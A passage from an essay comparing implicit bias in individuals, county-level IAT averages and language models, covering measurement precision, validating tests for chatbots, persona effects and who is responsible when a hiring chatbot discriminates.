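They tested this by removing the highest scorers from campuses with high averages and the lowest scorers from campuses with low ones. The more students they removed, the less stable the campus averages became. They concluded that the stability came from individuals. Payne and colleagues reply that those students' scores could also reflect their surroundings. Students who pass a Confederate monument on the way to class every day, for example, may have higher scores each time they take the test.

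Connor and Evers also show that averages can mislead. On the Project Implicit website, average bias is slightly higher on Sundays than on Fridays, and the averages for the days of the week are stable, with a correlation of 0.95. But the day of the week explains only 0.01% of the variation in individual scores, while a person's own earlier score explains 6%. The stable averages are therefore poor evidence that implicit bias is mainly a property of weekdays. Payne and colleagues answer that even a tiny difference could matter if discrimination across the country followed the same weekly pattern.

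The two sides agree on most of the statistics. Researchers could test their competing explanations by following people who move, ideally those whom a university or employer has assigned to a place at random. If their bias scores shifted towards the new local average, that would favour the explanation that surroundings influence bias. Until such studies are done, the correlations between regional bias and inequality do not show which one causes the other.

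Machery (2021), in *Anomalies in implicit attitudes research*, doubts that implicit attitudes are a useful concept. He raises problems with the validity and reliability of indirect tests, their ability to predict behaviour, and the evidence that what they measure causes behaviour. He also denies that the tests measure something unconscious. *Relationships between the race implicit association test and other measures* cites studies in which people predicted their own IAT results quite accurately, which supports him on that point.

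Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva (2022), in *How should we think about implicit measures and their empirical "anomalies"?*, agree with Machery that the tests do not reveal stable, unconscious attitudes. But they argue that the tests can still measure what comes to a person's mind in a particular situation. One person's IAT scores may therefore vary because of real changes in what comes to mind, as well as measurement error. Gawronski and his colleagues cite research in which scores became more stable when the test always included the same relevant context.

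They also point out that sorting words in an IAT is itself a behaviour. There is no reason to expect one behaviour to cause another, although both may have a common cause. Similarly, if a chatbot completes a word list in one conversation and rejects an applicant in another, the word list did not cause the rejection, but something learned in training may have influenced both.

So anyone who says that models have hidden, unconscious attitudes "like people do" is relying on a view of people that both Machery and these critics reject.

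### A crowd's associations in a single decision-maker

A language model resembles a crowd in some ways. It learns from the writing of very many people, so its associations need not match any one writer's. One person's unusual opinions have little influence on it, much as they have little influence on a county's average IAT score. Apsel and Jones describe human implicit bias as the result of learning which things tend to occur together. If they are right, people learn associations partly the way a model learns them from text, although people also learn from what they see and how others treat them.

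But the crowd behind a model is not a fair sample of any population, because some groups write much more of the text online than others. Averaging also does not remove errors that all the data share, as Payne and colleagues note about the IAT. After the model has learned from the crowd, a company changes its answers through alignment training, a step that has no equivalent in county averages.

Unlike an average of a crowd's associations, a model also makes decisions. If one manager unfairly rejects an applicant, another employer in the same county may hire them. But if all the employers use the same model, they may all reject that applicant. A model can therefore have associations like a crowd's and still affect people as a single powerful decision-maker would.

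### Without a group or a motive

Human prejudice often has a motive. People may look down on another group because they compete with it, fear it or want to feel good about their own. One objection to the comparison is that a model has no such motives, since it belongs to no ethnic group or gender and doesn't compete with immigrants for jobs. On this view, apparent prejudice in a model is only a pattern in its answers.

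The best reply is Johnson's example of Jan, in which a well-meaning colleague has no motive to think badly of older people. Group interest also doesn't explain why women sometimes link men with career more strongly than men do, as female health workers did in the study by Salles and colleagues.

*Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* cites research in which models rated their own writing above that of other models, even when people judged the texts equally good. The paper calls this a self-serving bias. But a model may simply rate text with familiar wording higher, which would require no self-interest.

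The objection therefore defeats the claim that models are prejudiced in the full human sense, but not the claim that they have biases in Johnson's sense. The missing motive also affects how we should expect models to behave. For example, competition for jobs may make people more hostile to immigrants, but we have no such reason to expect a model's bias to grow when unemployment rises, unless the text it is given changes too.

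### One model with many voices

A chatbot can write a racist speech for a character in a novel and then a reply from a civil rights lawyer. In the Straattaal study, the same models gave very different ratings depending on whether they answered as users or non-users of the dialect. It is not obvious which of these answers, if any, shows the model's own bias.

Gawronski, Brownstein and Madva argue that the same person, too, can respond differently to a group in different situations, and psychologists do not conclude from this that people have no biases. Researchers can measure how a model answers under the instructions that most users will encounter. An employer who screens applications with a chatbot needs to know how it behaves in that setting, even if it could answer differently in another.

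This reply is enough for an audit, but it does not show that the model has an attitude of its own. An actor who plays a bigot has opinions that differ from the character's, and we can ask about them after the play. But a chatbot's usual polite voice is also learned in training. Its answers in that voice matter most in practice, but they are not necessarily more sincere than its other answers. Researchers should therefore report a bias score together with the instructions they gave the model.

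### Tests made for people

A test that works for people may measure something else in a model. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) sets out the usual requirements for a test: *reliability* (its scores are consistent) and *validity* (it measures what it is supposed to measure). Psychologists check both in a sample of the people for whom they designed the test, so a test that has passed these checks with American adults still needs to be checked with chatbots.

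*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) lists ways such tests can fail. A model may produce its answers through a different process from the one the test assumes, or the correlations between its answers may change with the wording of the prompt. In one example, a model rates some demographic groups as less competent, and researchers take this as the model's implicit attitude when it is an effect of the training text.

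The training text is a cause of the ratings, but a bias can be real whatever caused it, and a person's stereotypes may also come from what they have read. The mistake is to infer an attitude from the ratings alone. *The Four Deadly Sins of Implicit Attitude Research* criticises a similar mistake in psychology, where researchers often equate a kind of test with the mental state it is meant to measure.

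The best reply is to validate the tests again for models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes an encouraging case in which Ma and colleagues adapted the IAT to measure whether models had positive or negative associations with neutral words. The scores correlated above 0.85 with how positive or negative the models' later writing was. A correlation of 0.85 accounts for about 72% of the variation, far more than the IAT explains in human behaviour.

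But this validates the test only for that purpose. A word association is much closer to the tone of a text than to a hiring decision, and the words were not about social groups.

### Knowing a stereotype in order to recognise it

A model that helps moderate an online forum must have learned the stereotype about women and driving to recognise a joke about it as sexist. A perfect score of zero on every association test might therefore reflect ignorance rather than fairness. This parallels Devine's distinction, drawn for people, between knowing a stereotype and endorsing it.

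*Could you be wrong* (2025) gives an example of such knowledge. After ChatGPT completed the Word Association Test of Bai and colleagues, it was prompted to reconsider its answers. ChatGPT then pointed out the bias in its associations, explained where the bias came from and suggested ways to reduce it. To show that it recognizes bias rather than just giving in to criticism, it would also have to defend an unbiased list when given the same prompt.

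The best reply to the objection is that a stereotype should not affect answers to unrelated questions. A doctor may need to know that many people see Black patients as uncooperative, but should not use that stereotype to decide who gets treatment. The first list ChatGPT wrote was still biased, and most users would never ask it to reconsider.

Knowledge held for good reasons can also lead to unfair choices. In The Brains Blog's *What can we learn from the Implicit Association Test?*, a discussion among philosophers, Neil Levy notes that an association between Black people and "bad" might come from a belief that they are bad or from a belief that others treat them badly. He argues that either belief could lead someone to prefer a white applicant. A model may likewise learn about discrimination from accurate reports and then discriminate in its recommendations. The objection is a good reason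 not to demand that models forget stereotypes, but it does not excuse decisions based on them.

### The same score for a person, a county and a model

Suppose a hiring manager scores 0.35 on the racial IAT, in the direction of preferring white people. The average score of 10,000 people in her county is also 0.35. A chatbot averages 0.35 over 50 runs of the Word Association Test too, but on a different scale.

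The manager's score is very imprecise. Cummins and Hussey (2025), in *The individual-level precision of implicit measures*, estimate that a single score of 0.35 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.68, which covers everything from almost no bias to a strong one. This interval reflects only how much her response times varied during one test. To include changes from one day to another, researchers can use the *standard error of measurement*:

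SEm = SD × √(1 − r)

Here SD is the standard deviation of people's scores and r is the correlation between their first and second tests. With an SD of 0.4 and an r of 0.5, the standard error is 0.28. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from roughly −0.20 to 0.90.

With the same standard deviation, the interval for the county's average is only 0.34 to 0.36. But people who choose to take an online test may not be typical of the county, and the chatbot's average depends on its prompt.

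| | The manager | The county | The chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief** | She may reject the stereotype or accept it. | Residents may disagree widely, and the average is nobody's belief. | The score shows an association under one set of instructions, not a belief. |
| **Blame** | She is responsible for how she treats applicants, not for her score. | Officials and employers are responsible for the practices they control. | The developer and the employer who uses it are responsible. |
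| **Remedy** | Use fixed criteria and check her decisions for unequal treatment. | Look for causes in housing, schools and policing. | Test its decisions, then change the data, the training or the hiring procedure. |

The county's high average score could justify investigating local hiring, but it would be unfair to use it as evidence against this manager, and just as wrong to use it to excuse her from responsibility for a discriminatory decision.

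The employer cannot blame the chatbot. If a test has already shown unequal treatment in the chatbot's hiring recommendations and the employer keeps using it, the employer is responsible for the result, whether or not the chatbot has anything like a human prejudice. If nobody has tested the recommendations, the score of 0.35 is a reason for the employer to test them before rejecting another applicant.

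The remedies also differ in how long they are likely to last. In *Varieties of Bias*, Johnson distinguishes changes inside a biased system from changes in the world it learns from. Changes inside the system are usually easier but often don't last long. A developer can retrain the chatbot within months, without waiting for the county to change. But the next model will learn from new text, and if that text carries the same associations, the developer will have to test and correct the model again.
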